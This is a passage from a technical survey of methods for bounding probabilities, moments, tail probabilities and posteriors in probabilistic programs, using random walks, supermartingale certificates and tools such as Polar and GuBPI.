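Their example is a walk on unreliable hardware. It starts at position 1 and moves up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4 until it reaches 100, but in each step the hardware fails with probability p = 10⁻⁷. The aim is a lower bound on the probability that the walk finishes without a failure. With f(x) = exp(ax + b), the condition from Jensen's inequality is

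¾a − ¼a ≥ −ln(1 − p),

so a can be about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Since f can't exceed 1 at position 100, the best b is −100a, and the bound is f(1) = exp(−99a), or about 0.9999802.

Jensen's inequality gives a nearly tight lower bound here. The walk takes 198 steps on average, and the bound is the probability that 198 steps pass without a failure. The true probability is only about 3 × 10⁻¹² higher.

The paper's results table gives 0.999984 for this benchmark, which can't be a lower bound for the printed program because it exceeds the true probability. The table's three figures for the benchmark, each for a different failure rate, all correspond to about 160 steps instead of 198. The program tested may have differed slightly from the one printed.

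The other benchmarks also concern the probability that a computation finishes on faulty hardware. For Ref, with p = 10⁻⁷, the algorithm proves a success probability of at least 0.998463, compared with the best earlier bound of 0.994885. This reduces the upper bound on failure from 0.0051 to 0.0015. For Newton, with failure rates of 0.0005 to 0.0015 per iteration, the lower bounds on success range from 0.73 down to 0.39. No benchmark took more than 1.2 seconds, but the researchers described the reachable states and proved almost sure termination by hand.

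All these events are fairly likely, and the method is much less suited to rare ones. For the walk between 0 and 20, Jensen's condition becomes ¼a − ¾a ≥ 0, so a can't be positive and f can't increase with the position. A lower bound on harm also has to be 0 at position 0, but an exponential function is positive there. Treating the last step to 0 separately doesn't help, because the condition at position 1 would then require f(2) to be at least four times f(1), and f can't increase. The algorithm therefore finds no lower bound for the walk, although h satisfies the rule behind it.

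### Programs that may never stop

The optional stopping theorem doesn't apply to a loop that runs forever with positive probability. *Lower Bounds for Possibly Divergent Probabilistic Programs* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that covers such loops. One of its examples is the random walk on a three-dimensional grid, which returns to its starting point with probability only about 0.34.

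Kura and colleagues call the technique guard strengthening. We make the loop condition stricter, so that the loop stops earlier, and count the additional stops as 0. This can only lower the result, so any lower bound for the new loop also holds for the original. If the new loop stops with probability 1, the rules above apply to it.

For the upward-drifting walk, we can stop the loop as soon as it reaches some position M. The probability of reaching 0 first, starting from position x, is

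(2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ᴹ)/(1 − 2⁻ᴹ).

From position 1, this gives a lower bound of 0.4995 for M = 10 and 0.4999995 for M = 20. The bounds approach the true value, 1/2, as M grows, but stay below it for every finite M.

Some loops don't allow even an approximation of this kind. Kura and colleagues give an example from Feng and colleagues in which the loop continues while x ≠ y. Each iteration sets x to y, swaps the two variables, or enters an endless inner loop, each with probability 1/3. The loop stops with probability 1/2. But whenever it continues, the next iteration has a 1/3 chance of never finishing. A stricter loop condition can remove this risk only by preventing all iterations, which gives a lower bound of 0.

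Kura and colleagues change the loop equation instead of the loop condition. They can reduce the weight of any branch, and here they set the weight of the endless branch to 0. The modified equation has only one solution, which is still 1/2 because the endless branch never contributed to the probability of stopping.

Their general rule proves uniqueness with a new kind of supermartingale. Suppose we already have an upper bound u that satisfies Φ(u) ≤ u. Write D(r) for the expected value of r after one more iteration, or 0 in states where the loop has stopped. If a finite, non-negative function r satisfies

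r ≥ u + D(r)

in every state, then the loop equation has exactly one solution that is nowhere above u. Any f that stays at or below u and passes the mirrored check is then a lower bound.

The reason is again that the contribution of unfinished runs tends to zero. Substituting the inequality into itself repeatedly gives r ≥ u + D(u) + D(D(u)) + …, where the terms of the sum are the values of restₙ for u. The sum is finite, so its terms tend to zero, and so do the corresponding terms for f, because f ≤ u. If u is the constant 1, the terms are the probabilities that the program is still running, and r is an ordinary ranking supermartingale, which exists only if the expected running time is finite. A smaller u weakens this requirement.

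For the upward-drifting walk, we can choose u(x) = (1/2)ˣ, and r(x) = 18 · (2/3)ˣ for x above 0, with r(0) = 1. Half of all runs from position 1 never stop, but they keep climbing towards positions where u is close to zero, so their contribution disappears. Since u satisfies the loop equation exactly, it is also a lower bound, and the probability of stopping from position 1 is exactly 1/2. The constant 1 no longer qualifies because it is above u. According to Kura and colleagues, no other method proves this exact value in a single proof.

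The rule also handles unbounded quantities. If we reverse the odds, so that the walk moves down with probability 2/3, its expected number of steps from position x is 3x. But 3x + 2ˣ − 1 also satisfies the running-time equation, and it gives 4 steps from position 1 instead of 3. With u(x) = 6x and r(x) = 9x(x + 3), the rule confirms 3x and excludes the false solution, which eventually rises above 6x.

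This method can't prove every exact value. The walk with equally likely steps reaches 0 with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite, so no suitable r exists. We can prove bounds arbitrarily close to the exact value by adding a small probability of aborting at each step. Proving that the walk reaches 0 from position 1 with probability at least 0.999 requires an abort probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step.

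Kura and colleagues built a tool that tries to prove a bound stated by the user. It searches for u, r, f and the modified equation together, using piecewise polynomial templates. The 20 benchmarks came mostly from earlier papers on lower bounds and included stopping probabilities, expected final values and running times. The tool proved the exact value as a lower bound on 14 of them, in at most 8.6 seconds each, and proved weaker bounds on five of the other six. On one of these five, the solver timed out on the exact value, 2, but proved a lower bound of 1.

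This success rate depends on which programs Kura and colleagues selected. They left out those with continuous distributions and those whose proofs need functions other than polynomials. The restriction to polynomials rules out their own proof for the upward-drifting walk, and h for the walk between 0 and 20. They couldn't compare the tool directly with earlier ones, partly because some had no public implementation and CEGISPRO2 didn't accept most of the benchmarks. They list the method of Feng and colleagues as not automated.

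### Why unrolling needs no conditions

Unrolling gives lower bounds without extra conditions for every program, but lower bounds are harder than upper bounds to prove by induction.

In the formula above, unrolling starts from f = 0, which passes the mirrored check. restₙ is 0 from the beginning because unfinished runs contribute nothing. Any number of unrollings therefore proves a lower bound without the extra conditions, which are needed when a single argument has to cover all iterations at once.

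Unrolling is usually the simpler way to refute a safety claim about one program. For the walk, unrolling 27 steps proved that harm is more likely than 10⁻¹⁰, without guessing a function. An inductive proof is more useful when runs last very long. Proving that the walk with equally likely steps stops with probability 0.999 takes about 640,000 unrollings, whereas the certificate with a small probability of giving up is one short formula.

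Induction can also prove a bound for a whole family of programs. Suppose the upper barrier of the walk is N instead of 20. Unrolling gives a lower bound of 0 until step N − 1 and needs a separate calculation for each N. The function (3ˣ − 1)/(3ᴺ − 1) passes the mirrored check for every N, so the probability of harm from position 1 is always at least 2/(3ᴺ − 1).

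## Bounds on moments and tails

Lower bounds also help to prove that extreme values are unlikely. If we have upper and lower bounds on a quantity's mean and can limit how widely it varies, we can show that it is rarely far above that mean. Such analyses use the moments of a quantity X. The k-th moment is E[Xᵏ], the expected value of Xᵏ, so the mean is the first moment. The inductive rules of the last two sections can bound these moments, and a tail inequality then gives a bound on the probability P(X ≥ d). When X is a program's running time, as it often is, this also bounds the residual mass after a given number of unrollings.

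### Four inequalities

Markov's inequality applies to any X that is never negative. For d > 0,

P(X ≥ d) ≤ E[X]/d

because a larger probability would push the mean above E[X]. Applying the inequality to Xᵏ gives the bound E[Xᵏ]/dᵏ, which falls faster as d grows.

Cantelli's inequality uses the variance V, the expected squared distance of X from its mean. X can be negative, but V must be finite. For a > 0,

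P(X ≥ E[X] + a) ≤ V/(V + a²).

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is for a supermartingale M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on that changes by at most c in each step:

P(Mₙ ≥ M₀ + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2nc²)) for t ≥ 0.

According to Valiant and Wootters (2026), in *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds*, Azuma and Hoeffding proved it independently in the 1960s.

The exponential-moment inequality is Markov's inequality for e^(tX), with any t > 0 for which the expected value is finite:

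P(X ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tX)]/e^(td).

### How long the walk runs

To compare the inequalities, we remove the walk's upper barrier and let T be the number of steps the walk takes to get from position 1 to 0. The walk always takes a first step, which leads to position 2 with probability 1/4. From there, it must come down one position twice. The mean m therefore satisfies m = 1 + ¼ · 2m, which gives m = 2. A similar equation gives E[T²] = 10, so the variance is 10 − 2² = 6.

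By Markov's inequality, the walk runs for 200 steps or longer with probability at most 2/200 = 0.01. Cantelli's inequality, with a = 198, gives an upper bound of 6/(6 + 198²), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires a supermartingale. The position falls by 1/2 per step on average, so the position after n steps plus n/2 stays constant on average and is therefore a supermartingale. This sum changes by +3/2 or −1/2 in each step, so the bound on its step size is c = 3/2. If the walk is still running after 200 steps, its position is at least 1 and the sum has risen by at least 100. The probability of that is at most exp(−100²/(2 · 200 · 2.25)), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

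An exponential function rˣ of the position x gives a much better bound. One step multiplies rˣ by r/4 + 3/(4r) on average. This factor is smallest at r = √3, where both terms equal √3/4 and the sum is √3/2, or about 0.866. The function starts at √3. If we count finished runs as 0, its expected value after n steps is at most √3 · 0.866ⁿ. The function is at least √3 on every unfinished run, so the probability of still running after n steps is at most 0.866ⁿ. For n = 200, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

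The table compares these bounds and also shows how large d must be before each method proves that P(T ≥ d) is at most 10⁻⁹:

| Method | Bound on P(T ≥ 200) | d needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, using the mean | 0.01 | 2,000,000,000 |
| Cantelli | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 77,500 |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 370 |
| Markov, using (T − 2)⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1,060 |
| Exponential function √3ˣ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | about 145 |
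| Exact probability | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 106 |

The fourth power gives a tighter bound than Azuma–Hoeffding at 200 steps, but Azuma–Hoeffding reaches 10⁻⁹ in far fewer steps because its bound decreases exponentially. Azuma–Hoeffding is loose here because it uses only the largest possible change. A version based on Hoeffding's lemma uses the distance between the two possible changes, which is only 2, and gives 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for 200 steps.

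### Martingale expressions

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, automated the search for martingales such as the position plus n/2. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. Their tool uses a template and Farkas' lemma to search for linear expressions in the program variables that are martingales. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds the probability that such an expression drifts far from its starting value.

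The paper's first example adds up 500 uniform draws between 0 and 1. If x is the sum after i draws, 2x − i is a martingale that starts at 0 and changes by at most 1 per draw. Applying the inequality in both directions with t = 50 shows that the final value, 2x − 500, is 50 or more away from 0 with probability at most 2e^(−2.5), or 0.164. The paper concludes that x is between 200 and 300 with probability at least 0.84. This is true but much weaker than it could be. 2x − 500 is within 50 of 0 exactly when x is between 225 and 275, so the calculation proves a probability of at least 0.835 for that narrower range. For the range from 200 to 300, t is 100 and the probability is at least 0.9999.

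The same proof works for any distribution on the same range with mean 1/2, such as a truncated normal. It wouldn't work for an untruncated normal, because no constant c limits the change. The bound also depends on the number of steps, so the method is easiest to use when a loop runs a fixed number of times.

Some loops need a different expression at each location in the code. For the counter that increases until a coin shows tails, no multiple of x is a martingale. But we get one by using x inside the loop and x − 1 after it. It starts at 0, so the expected final value of x − 1 is also 0, and the counter's mean is 1. (This last step needs the optional stopping theorem, whose conditions the counter meets.)

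### Higher moments of the running time

A bound on the second moment of a running time also requires a bound on the first. If a program takes one step and then R more, the square of its running time is

(1 + R)² = 1 + 2R + R²

and the middle term involves the mean of R. Kura, Urabe and Hasuo (2018), in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments*, therefore search for several functions at once. For two moments, they need non-negative functions f₁ and f₂ that satisfy

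f₁ ≥ 1 + D(f₁)

f₂ ≥ 1 + 2 · D(f₁) + D(f₂)

wherever the program is still running. Here D(f) is the expected value of f after one more step. Then f₁ and f₂ are upper bounds on the first two moments from every starting state. As with other upper bounds, Park induction proves this without extra conditions. For the walk, f₁ = 2x and f₂ = 4x² + 6x satisfy both conditions with equality, and at x = 1 they give the exact moments 2 and 10.

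After bounding K moments, the method applies Markov's inequality to each and keeps the smallest resulting bound. For a program that collects four coupons, the first five moments give upper bounds of 0.68, 0.31, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.105 on the probability of taking 100 or more program steps.

The smallest of these bounds, p, is the best possible given only the upper bounds on the moments, because a quantity that equals d with probability p and 0 otherwise satisfies all of those moment bounds.

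The programs can also contain choices without probabilities. In one example, two variables start at 2, and each round adds a uniform draw between −2 and 1 to one of them. An adversary picks which one, trying to keep both positive as long as possible. The method proves that the program takes 400 steps or more with probability at most 0.0684.

The tool can also handle programs that run too long to simulate. For a walk starting at 200 million, it proved in less than 0.02 seconds that the probability of taking 10¹¹ steps or more is at most about 0.05.

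The searches often fail above the first moment. Linear templates can't bound the second moment of an ordinary walk because it grows with the square of the starting position. Polynomial templates can, but the searches took up to six minutes and had numerical errors. For the third moment of one walk, the solver reported that no solution existed, although the researchers could verify one by hand.

### Why a variance bound needs a lower bound on the mean

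The variance equals E[X²] − E[X]². To bound it from above, we combine an upper bound on E[X²] with a lower bound on E[X], because subtracting too much would make the result too small. For the walk, knowing only that E[T²] is at most 10 gives a variance of at most 10. Knowing also that the mean is at least 2 lowers this bound to 6, which is the exact variance.

The difference matters more for longer runs. Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2020), in *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs*, study a walk that starts at 0, adds a uniform draw between −1 and 2 in each step, and stops at d or above. Their tool proves these bounds on its number of steps, X:

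2d ≤ E[X] ≤ 2d + 4

E[X²] ≤ 4d² + 22d + 28.

Subtracting (2d)² leaves a variance of at most 22d + 28. Without the lower bound on the mean, the variance bound would grow with d² instead of d.

Bounds on the moments give upper bounds on the probability that the walk takes at least 4d steps, about twice the mean. Cantelli's inequality also needs the upper bound on the mean, 2d + 4, to show that the mean is at least 2d − 4 below 4d. With d = 100, Markov's inequality gives 0.51 using the first moment and 0.26 using the second, and Cantelli's gives 0.055. As d grows, the first two bounds approach 1/2 and 1/4, but Cantelli's approaches 0.

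By the standard formula for random walks, the true variance grows like 6d, so for large d the certified bound is almost four times the true value. Most of the excess comes from uncertainty about the mean. The upper and lower bounds on the mean differ by only 4, but their squares differ by 16d + 16.

Higher central moments, which are expected powers of the difference from the mean, involve more such subtractions. An upper bound on the fourth central moment requires lower bounds on the first and third ordinary moments, so the tool calculates an interval for every moment. The lower bounds need extra conditions, as in the last section. The tool checks that a high enough moment of the running time is finite and that each assignment changes a variable by at most a constant.

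Wang, Hoffmann and Reps bounded moments up to the fourth for the walk and coupon programs in the main comparison, using only linear programming and taking under ten seconds each. The analysis reuses its results for each function, and its running time grew almost linearly on artificial programs of up to 16,000 lines. For a walk that moves down with probability 0.6, the variance bound of 1,920 is exact. But errors can accumulate in the higher moments. For one walk with real-valued steps, the bound on the fourth central moment was 447 million and the bound on the fourth ordinary moment was 306 million, although the true central moment can't be the higher one when the quantity is never negative.

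### Exact moments

For some loops, bounds on the moments are unnecessary because the moments can be calculated exactly. *This Is the Moment for Probabilistic Loops* (Moosbrugger, Stankovič and colleagues, 2022) gives them as formulas in the number of iterations n. Its tool, Polar, which was also part of the comparison with Diabolo, turns the loop body into linear equations that relate the moments after n + 1 iterations to those after n. A computer can always solve such systems, so the user doesn't have to supply a template.

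One of their examples is Herman's protocol, which helps computers in a ring recover from faults. In the example, three computers start with three tokens and need to reach a state with only one. Polar finds that the expected number of tokens after n rounds is 1 + 2 · 4⁻ⁿ. The number of tokens is always 1 or 3, so the probability that three remain is exactly 4⁻ⁿ. After 15 rounds it is about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, below a threshold of 10⁻⁹.

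More generally, if a variable has k possible values, its first k − 1 moments determine its whole distribution. The walk between 0 and 20 has 21 possible positions, so its first 20 moments are enough.

The method works for every loop in which branches test only variables with finitely many possible values and no other variable depends on its own powers, which excludes assignments such as x := x². The loop can draw from continuous distributions. Without its upper barrier, the walk falls outside this class because the loop condition tests a position that can be arbitrarily large. *Polar* (2026), a recent description of the tool, still lists restrictions on the programs the tool accepts. It also states that the tool finds the strongest polynomial invariant for loops without randomness.

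### Heavy tails and infinite moments

Even exact moments give limited information about very rare events. With K moments, the bound on P(X ≥ d) eventually falls only like 1/dᴷ. Zaiser and colleagues note this when they compare Polar's tail bounds with their own geometric bounds, which fall exponentially.

With enough moments, Markov's inequality would do at least as well as an exponential bound. To see why, let p be the smallest value of E[Xᵏ]/dᵏ over all k. Then

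E[e^(tX)] = Σ tᵏE[Xᵏ]/k! ≥ p · Σ tᵏdᵏ/k! = p · e^(td)

so the exponential bound is at least p. But this may require a very high moment. For the walk at 200 steps, the largest terms in the second sum are those near k = 29, whereas the programs above calculate four or five moments.

Some programs have no exponential tail bound. Kura, Urabe and Hasuo give a loop that continues after its n-th test with probability n²/(n + 1)². It completes at least d iterations with probability 1/(d + 1)², so the mean is finite but the second moment is infinite. The tool took nine minutes to bound the mean running time by 13.15 program steps. Markov's inequality then gives a tail bound that falls like 1/d, although the true probability falls like 1/d².

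If the mean is infinite too, Markov's inequality in its usual form says nothing. The inequality is more general, however. For any non-negative function φ that never decreases, with φ(d) > 0,

P(X ≥ d) ≤ E[φ(X)]/φ(d)

and a slowly growing φ can have a finite expected value when X does not.

In the earlier loop that doubles Y until a coin shows tails, Y has an infinite mean, but the expected value of √Y is about 1.71. The probability that Y reaches a million is therefore at most 1.71/1,000, or about 0.0017. Using Y^0.9 instead lowers the bound to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, because reaching a million takes 20 doublings. The number of doublings has an exponential tail, so analysing it works better here than analysing Y.

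For the running time T of the walk with equally likely steps, stopped only at 0, we can use the function φ(T) = 1 − sᵀ, with s slightly below 1. This function never exceeds 1. The expected value g of sᵀ from position 1 satisfies g = s · (½ + ½g²), because after a step up the walk must come down two levels to reach 0. With s = 1 − 1/d, the resulting bound on P(T ≥ d) is about 2.2/√d. For d = 640,000 steps, the bound is 0.0028, while the true probability is about 0.001.

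*New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Fu and Chatterjee, 2018) presents a general method for such loops. Given a supermartingale whose average absolute change in each step stays above some minimum, the method proves almost-sure termination and gives an explicit bound on the probability that the loop is still running after n steps. Even with a tight bound, a loop that terminates slowly needs very many steps before this probability falls below a small threshold.

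## Bounding posteriors when the evidence is improbable

When a program contains observations, a tight bound on an unnormalised probability can still give a loose bound on the posterior. The posterior probability of an event U is μ(U)/Z, where μ(U) is its unnormalised probability and Z is the normalising constant. Dividing by a small Z enlarges any error in μ(U).

### Bounding a quotient

Suppose μ(U) lies between l and u, and Z lies between l_Z and u_Z. Then

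l/u_Z ≤ posterior ≤ u/l_Z.

An upper bound on the posterior therefore requires a lower bound on Z. For example, if we know only that the probability of a run both satisfying the evidence and ending in harm is at most 10⁻¹², the posterior probability of harm could still be 1, because the evidence might be just as improbable.

This rule is correct but wasteful. Z includes μ(U), so the upper bound assumes that μ(U) is as large as possible in the numerator and as small as possible in the denominator. To avoid this, write a for the unnormalised probability of the event and b for that of its complement, which covers the runs that satisfy the evidence but end somewhere else. Then Z = a + b, and the posterior is a/(a + b). This fraction rises with a and falls with b. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b between b₁ and b₂, then

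a₁/(a₁ + b₂) ≤ posterior ≤ a₂/(a₂ + b₁).

The upper bound cannot exceed 1. Given only these four numbers, no tighter bounds are possible, because a and b could take the values that produce either bound.

The die game shows the difference. After three unrollings, a single throw has an unnormalised probability between 1/6 and 5/18, and the residual mass is 1/9. Zaiser and colleagues calculate that Z is between 2/9 and 1/3, so the plain rule gives an upper bound of (5/18)/(2/9) = 5/4. For the sharper rule, we need a lower bound on b. The only finished runs with more than one throw are those with two throws, so b is at least 1/18. The upper bound becomes

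(5/18)/(5/18 + 1/18) = 5/6.

Both rules give a lower bound of 1/2, so the published interval [1/2, 5/4] shrinks to [1/2, 5/6] without extra computation (own calculation). The true value is 2/3. For exactly two throws, the published interval [1/6, 3/4] shrinks to [1/6, 1/2], and the true value is 2/9.

No unfinished run can end with a single throw, so a is exactly 1/6 and the upper bound falls further, to (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/18) = 3/4.

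In the residual mass method, the plain rule divides by the lower bound on Z, and the sharper rule divides by that bound plus the residual mass R, so the two rules give nearly the same answer once R is much smaller than Z. The sharper rule helps most when we have done little unrolling or the evidence is improbable. It can't replace further unrolling, though, because its upper bound is close to 1 when R is much larger than Z.

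### How rare evidence magnifies errors

If our bound on a is too high by r, the bound on the posterior is too high by about r/Z. An error of r in Z changes the posterior by only about r/Z times the posterior, which is small when the posterior is small. So for a rare harm, we need a very precise bound on a, but a lower bound on Z within a factor of 2 of the true value at most doubles the final bound.

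Suppose the harm threshold is 10⁻⁹ and the evidence has probability 10⁻⁶. To prove that the posterior probability of harm is below the threshold, we must show that a is below 10⁻¹⁵. A method that leaves a gap between its bounds must therefore reduce the gap to about 10⁻¹⁵, a million times smaller than without evidence.

How much extra work this takes depends on the method (own calculations):

- The residual mass of the downward-drifting walk shrinks by a factor of at least 0.866 per step in the long run, so reducing it a millionfold takes about 96 more steps.
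- For the walk with equally likely steps and no upper barrier, the residual mass falls only with the square root of the number of steps, so the same reduction takes 10¹² times as many steps.
- For the triangle event, adaptive splitting needs a million times as many boxes.

Supermartingale certificates avoid this problem when their error is proportional to the true probability. The certificate for the walk is about 1.5 times the probability of harm, and dividing by Z leaves that factor unchanged.

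### The walk, given that it reached 5

Suppose we learn that the walk between 0 and 20, which starts at position 1, reached position 5 at some point. The formula for the gambler's ruin problem gives the probability of this evidence as

(3¹ − 1)/(3⁵ − 1) = 2/242 = 1/121.

Every run that ends at 20 passes through 5, so a is the probability of harm, 2/(3²⁰ − 1). The posterior probability of harm is therefore 242/(3²⁰ − 1), or about 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ (own calculation). The walk meets a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹ without the evidence, but the posterior probability is about 69 times that threshold.

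To bound the posterior without the exact solution, we can use the certificate 3⁻¹⁹ as an upper bound on a. Four upward steps in a row take the walk from 1 to 5, so Z is at least (1/4)⁴ = 1/256. Dividing gives

3⁻¹⁹ × 256 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

This is about 3.2 times the true value. The certificate contributes a factor of 1.5, and the lower bound on the evidence contributes 2.1. The second factor is easy to reduce by following the walk for ten steps, which raises the lower bound on Z from 0.0039 to 0.0077 and lowers the upper bound on the posterior to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The a/(a + b) formula makes no visible difference, because a is tiny compared with b.

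In this case we can also avoid the division. When the walk first reaches 5, its earlier steps don't affect what follows, so the posterior probability of harm is the probability of harm from position 5. The certificate bounds that by 3⁻¹⁵, or 6.97 × 10⁻⁸, which is within half a percent of the true value. If the evidence left several positions possible, the largest value of the certificate among them would still be a valid bound.

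This shortcut works only if the evidence is complete before the harm can occur. It doesn't work for the pedestrian, whose step counter gives its reading only when she gets home. For such programs we need bounds on both the numerator and the denominator of the quotient.

### Weights above 1

With continuous evidence, the residual mass argument itself can fail, because weights above 1 let the unfinished runs add more than their own probability to an event. This happens in the following loop:

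```
while flip(1/2):
    multiply the weight by 3/2
```

A run with k rounds has probability (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹ and weight (3/2)ᵏ, so it contributes ½ · (3/4)ᵏ. Summing over all k gives Z = 2. After ten rounds, the loop is still running with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, but those runs contribute 2 · (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.11, to Z. An upper bound that allowed only 0.001 for them would be too low (own calculation).

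If every run makes exactly one observation and its weight is at most M, we can repair the argument by counting the unfinished runs as M · R. Dividing all the weights by M has the same effect and leaves the posterior unchanged, because it divides a and Z by the same number. But in a loop, the number of observations varies between runs, so rescaling the weight of each observation changes the posterior. In the program above, dividing each weight by 3/2 would remove the evidence entirely, and the posterior probability of no rounds would be 1/2 instead of the correct 1/4.

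A program may also have no posterior to bound, because Z can be infinite. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* gives an example, a loop like the one above but with a weight of 3 per round. Each round then contributes 1.5 times as much to Z as the one before, so the sum diverges.

Even a single observation can make Z infinite. In an example from Saad, a program draws a variance X from a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is uniform between 0 and 1. It then observes the value 0 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance X. The density of this observation is 1/√(2πX), which grows without limit as X approaches 0. When the shape parameter is 1/2 or less, small values of X are probable enough to make Z infinite. A tool that assumes Z is finite could report bounds on a posterior that doesn't exist.

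### Bounding expected weights with polynomials

The 2024 paper on polynomial solving bounds the numerator and denominator of the quotient without unrolling the loop. Let w(σ) be the expected final weight of a run that starts in state σ. Z is the average of w over the possible starting states. To bound the unnormalised probability of an event U, the method ends the program with a line that sets the weight to 0 if the result is outside U, and bounds Z for this new program. It then combines the bounds using the plain quotient rule.

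The simplest case is a program that stops with probability 1 and makes one observation at the end, with a bounded weight. The pedestrian program is an example. Let p be her distance from home, d the distance she has walked so far, and g(d) the density of the step counter's reading if she stops after d km. Each step has a random length s. A bounded function h is an upper bound on the expected weight if

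½ · E[h(p + s, d + s)] + ½ · E[h(p − s, d + s) if s ≤ p, and g(d + s) otherwise] ≤ h(p, d).

The first term covers steps away from home, and the second covers steps towards home, which may end the walk. This is the supermartingale rule with a final weight in place of an event. Reversing the inequality gives lower bounds, because h is bounded and the program stops with probability 1. The same approach works if a program makes a limited number of observations with bounded weights, or if the weights in a loop never exceed 1.

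The tool searches for h using a polynomial template. If all the program's conditions and assignments are linear, Handelman's theorem reduces the problem to linear programming. For polynomial programs, Putinar's theorem reduces it to semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation.

Polynomials approximate functions well on a bounded region but poorly on an unbounded one. For the pedestrian, the direct approach produced only trivial constant bounds, even with polynomials of high degree. The researchers therefore truncate the program, stopping any run in which p or d exceeds 5 km. For the lower bound, a stopped run gets weight 0. For the upper bound, it gets 2.1 × 10⁻³³⁰, the density of a reading of 1.1 km after a 5 km walk. This is safe because such a run ends with a total distance of at least 5 km. Either she has already walked that far, or she is 5 km from home and still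 has to walk back. (The paper says that she has walked 5 km in both cases, but someone who starts 3 km out can reach the 5 km mark after 2 km.)

A single polynomial is also unlikely to be tight for every starting point. In the experiments, the tool divides the range of the pedestrian's possible starting points into 60 equal parts and, for each part, finds the polynomial with the lowest value at the midpoint. Each polynomial is a valid bound over the whole range, so integrating each one over its own part and adding the results gives a sound bound.

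The normal density g is not a polynomial, so the tool replaces it with a piecewise polynomial approximation and widens the final bounds by the largest possible error. In the paper's worked example, this error is 10⁻⁵. That is small enough for plotting the posterior of the starting point, but dividing by Z makes it about 10⁻⁵/Z. A proof that a posterior probability is below 10⁻⁹ would need a far better approximation.

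### Weights above 1 inside a loop

For loops with larger weights, the researchers prove a new version of the optional stopping theorem. Suppose the probability that the loop is still running after n steps falls at least as fast as e^(−c₂n), and no single weight exceeds e^(c₃). If c₂ is greater than c₃, unfinished runs become rare faster than their weights can grow, so their contribution tends to zero. The change in the variables at each step must also be bounded, which prevents a polynomial in them from growing exponentially.

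Under these conditions, the inequality above gives valid upper bounds once it includes the weights in the loop body, and the reverse inequality gives valid lower bounds. The upper bounds also need the conditions because a polynomial can be negative in some states, and the ordinary upper-bound rule covers only non-negative functions.

In the loop with weight 3/2, c₂ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and c₃ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the theorem applies. It doesn't apply with weight 3, where c₃ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

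The paper's main example is a simplified model from the study of how species evolve:

```
lambda := uniform(0, 2)
time := 10; amount := 0
while time ≥ 0:
    time := time − uniform(0, 0.5)
    if flip(lambda/2):
        amount := amount + uniform(0, 0.01)
        multiply the weight by 1.1
return lambda
```

The aim is to infer the birth rate, lambda. Each round takes 0.25 units of time on average, so a typical run has about 40 rounds. At the highest birth rate, every round multiplies the weight by 1.1, and the expected weight is about 50 (own calculation). At a birth rate of 0, the weight stays at 1. The posterior density is therefore about 50 times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom. The tool took about 15 seconds to compute each bound, and the results matched a simulation with a million samples.

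### Polynomial solving compared with GuBPI

The researchers compared their tool with GuBPI on eight programs, mostly variants of the pedestrian. In all but the original, the step counter's error has a standard deviation of 5 km instead of 0.1 km, or the program is a different one altogether:

| Program | Polynomial solving | GuBPI |
|---|---|---|
| Original pedestrian | 3,177 s | 5,266 s |
| Pedestrian with the less accurate counter | 42 s | 648 s |
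| Four versions with beta-distributed steps | 100 to 228 s | 645 to 686 s, no useful bounds |
| Another pedestrian variant, PdMB(v5) | 88 s | 392 s |
| Para-recur, a recursive program | 37 s | 254 s |

On the original program, polynomial solving gave tighter bounds than GuBPI, except that GuBPI's upper bounds were tighter for starting points within 0.7 km of home.

The less accurate counter makes the problem harder for GuBPI, which can no longer abandon long walks without much effect on its bounds. With a standard deviation of 5 km, a 5 km walk still has 74% of the largest possible weight. The researchers themselves attribute GuBPI's looser bounds to widening.

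For the versions with beta-distributed steps, GuBPI's unnormalised lower bounds were all 0. Without a positive lower bound on the normalising constant, the quotient rule gave only the interval from 0 to infinity. The a/(a + b) formula wouldn't have helped, because its upper bound is 1 when b₁ = 0.

The running times may favour the new tool somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings to produce bounds at least comparable to GuBPI's. All the programs consist of a single loop. The researchers acknowledge that numerical errors in the optimisation solvers can make the results unsound. Near 3 km, some upper bounds on the pedestrian's posterior were below zero, which is impossible for a correct bound.

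A further experiment bounded ordinary probabilities in programs without observations. On the first query of cav-ex-7, polynomial solving gave [0.9698, 1] and GuBPI gave [0.7381, 1]. On cav-ex-5, the intervals didn't overlap:

| Query | Polynomial solving | GuBPI | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cav-ex-5, Q1 | [0.8251, 0.9351] | [0.5768, 0.6374] | 0.9098 |
| cav-ex-5, Q2 | [0.9405, 1.0000] | [0.5768, 0.6375] | 0.9645 |

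Checking the normalising constant Z settles this disagreement without a simulation. The program stops with probability 1 and makes no observations, so Z must be 1, but GuBPI's upper bound on Z was 0.6981. The researchers suggest that GuBPI missed some of the program's runs. Anyone can test a bounding tool this way by removing the observations from a program that always stops and checking that the bounds on Z include 1.

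### Evidence about a whole run

So far, both the event and the evidence have concerned a program that stops. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* introduces temporal posterior inference, in which both can be omega-regular properties of an infinite run. If φ is the property of interest and ψ the evidence, the posterior is

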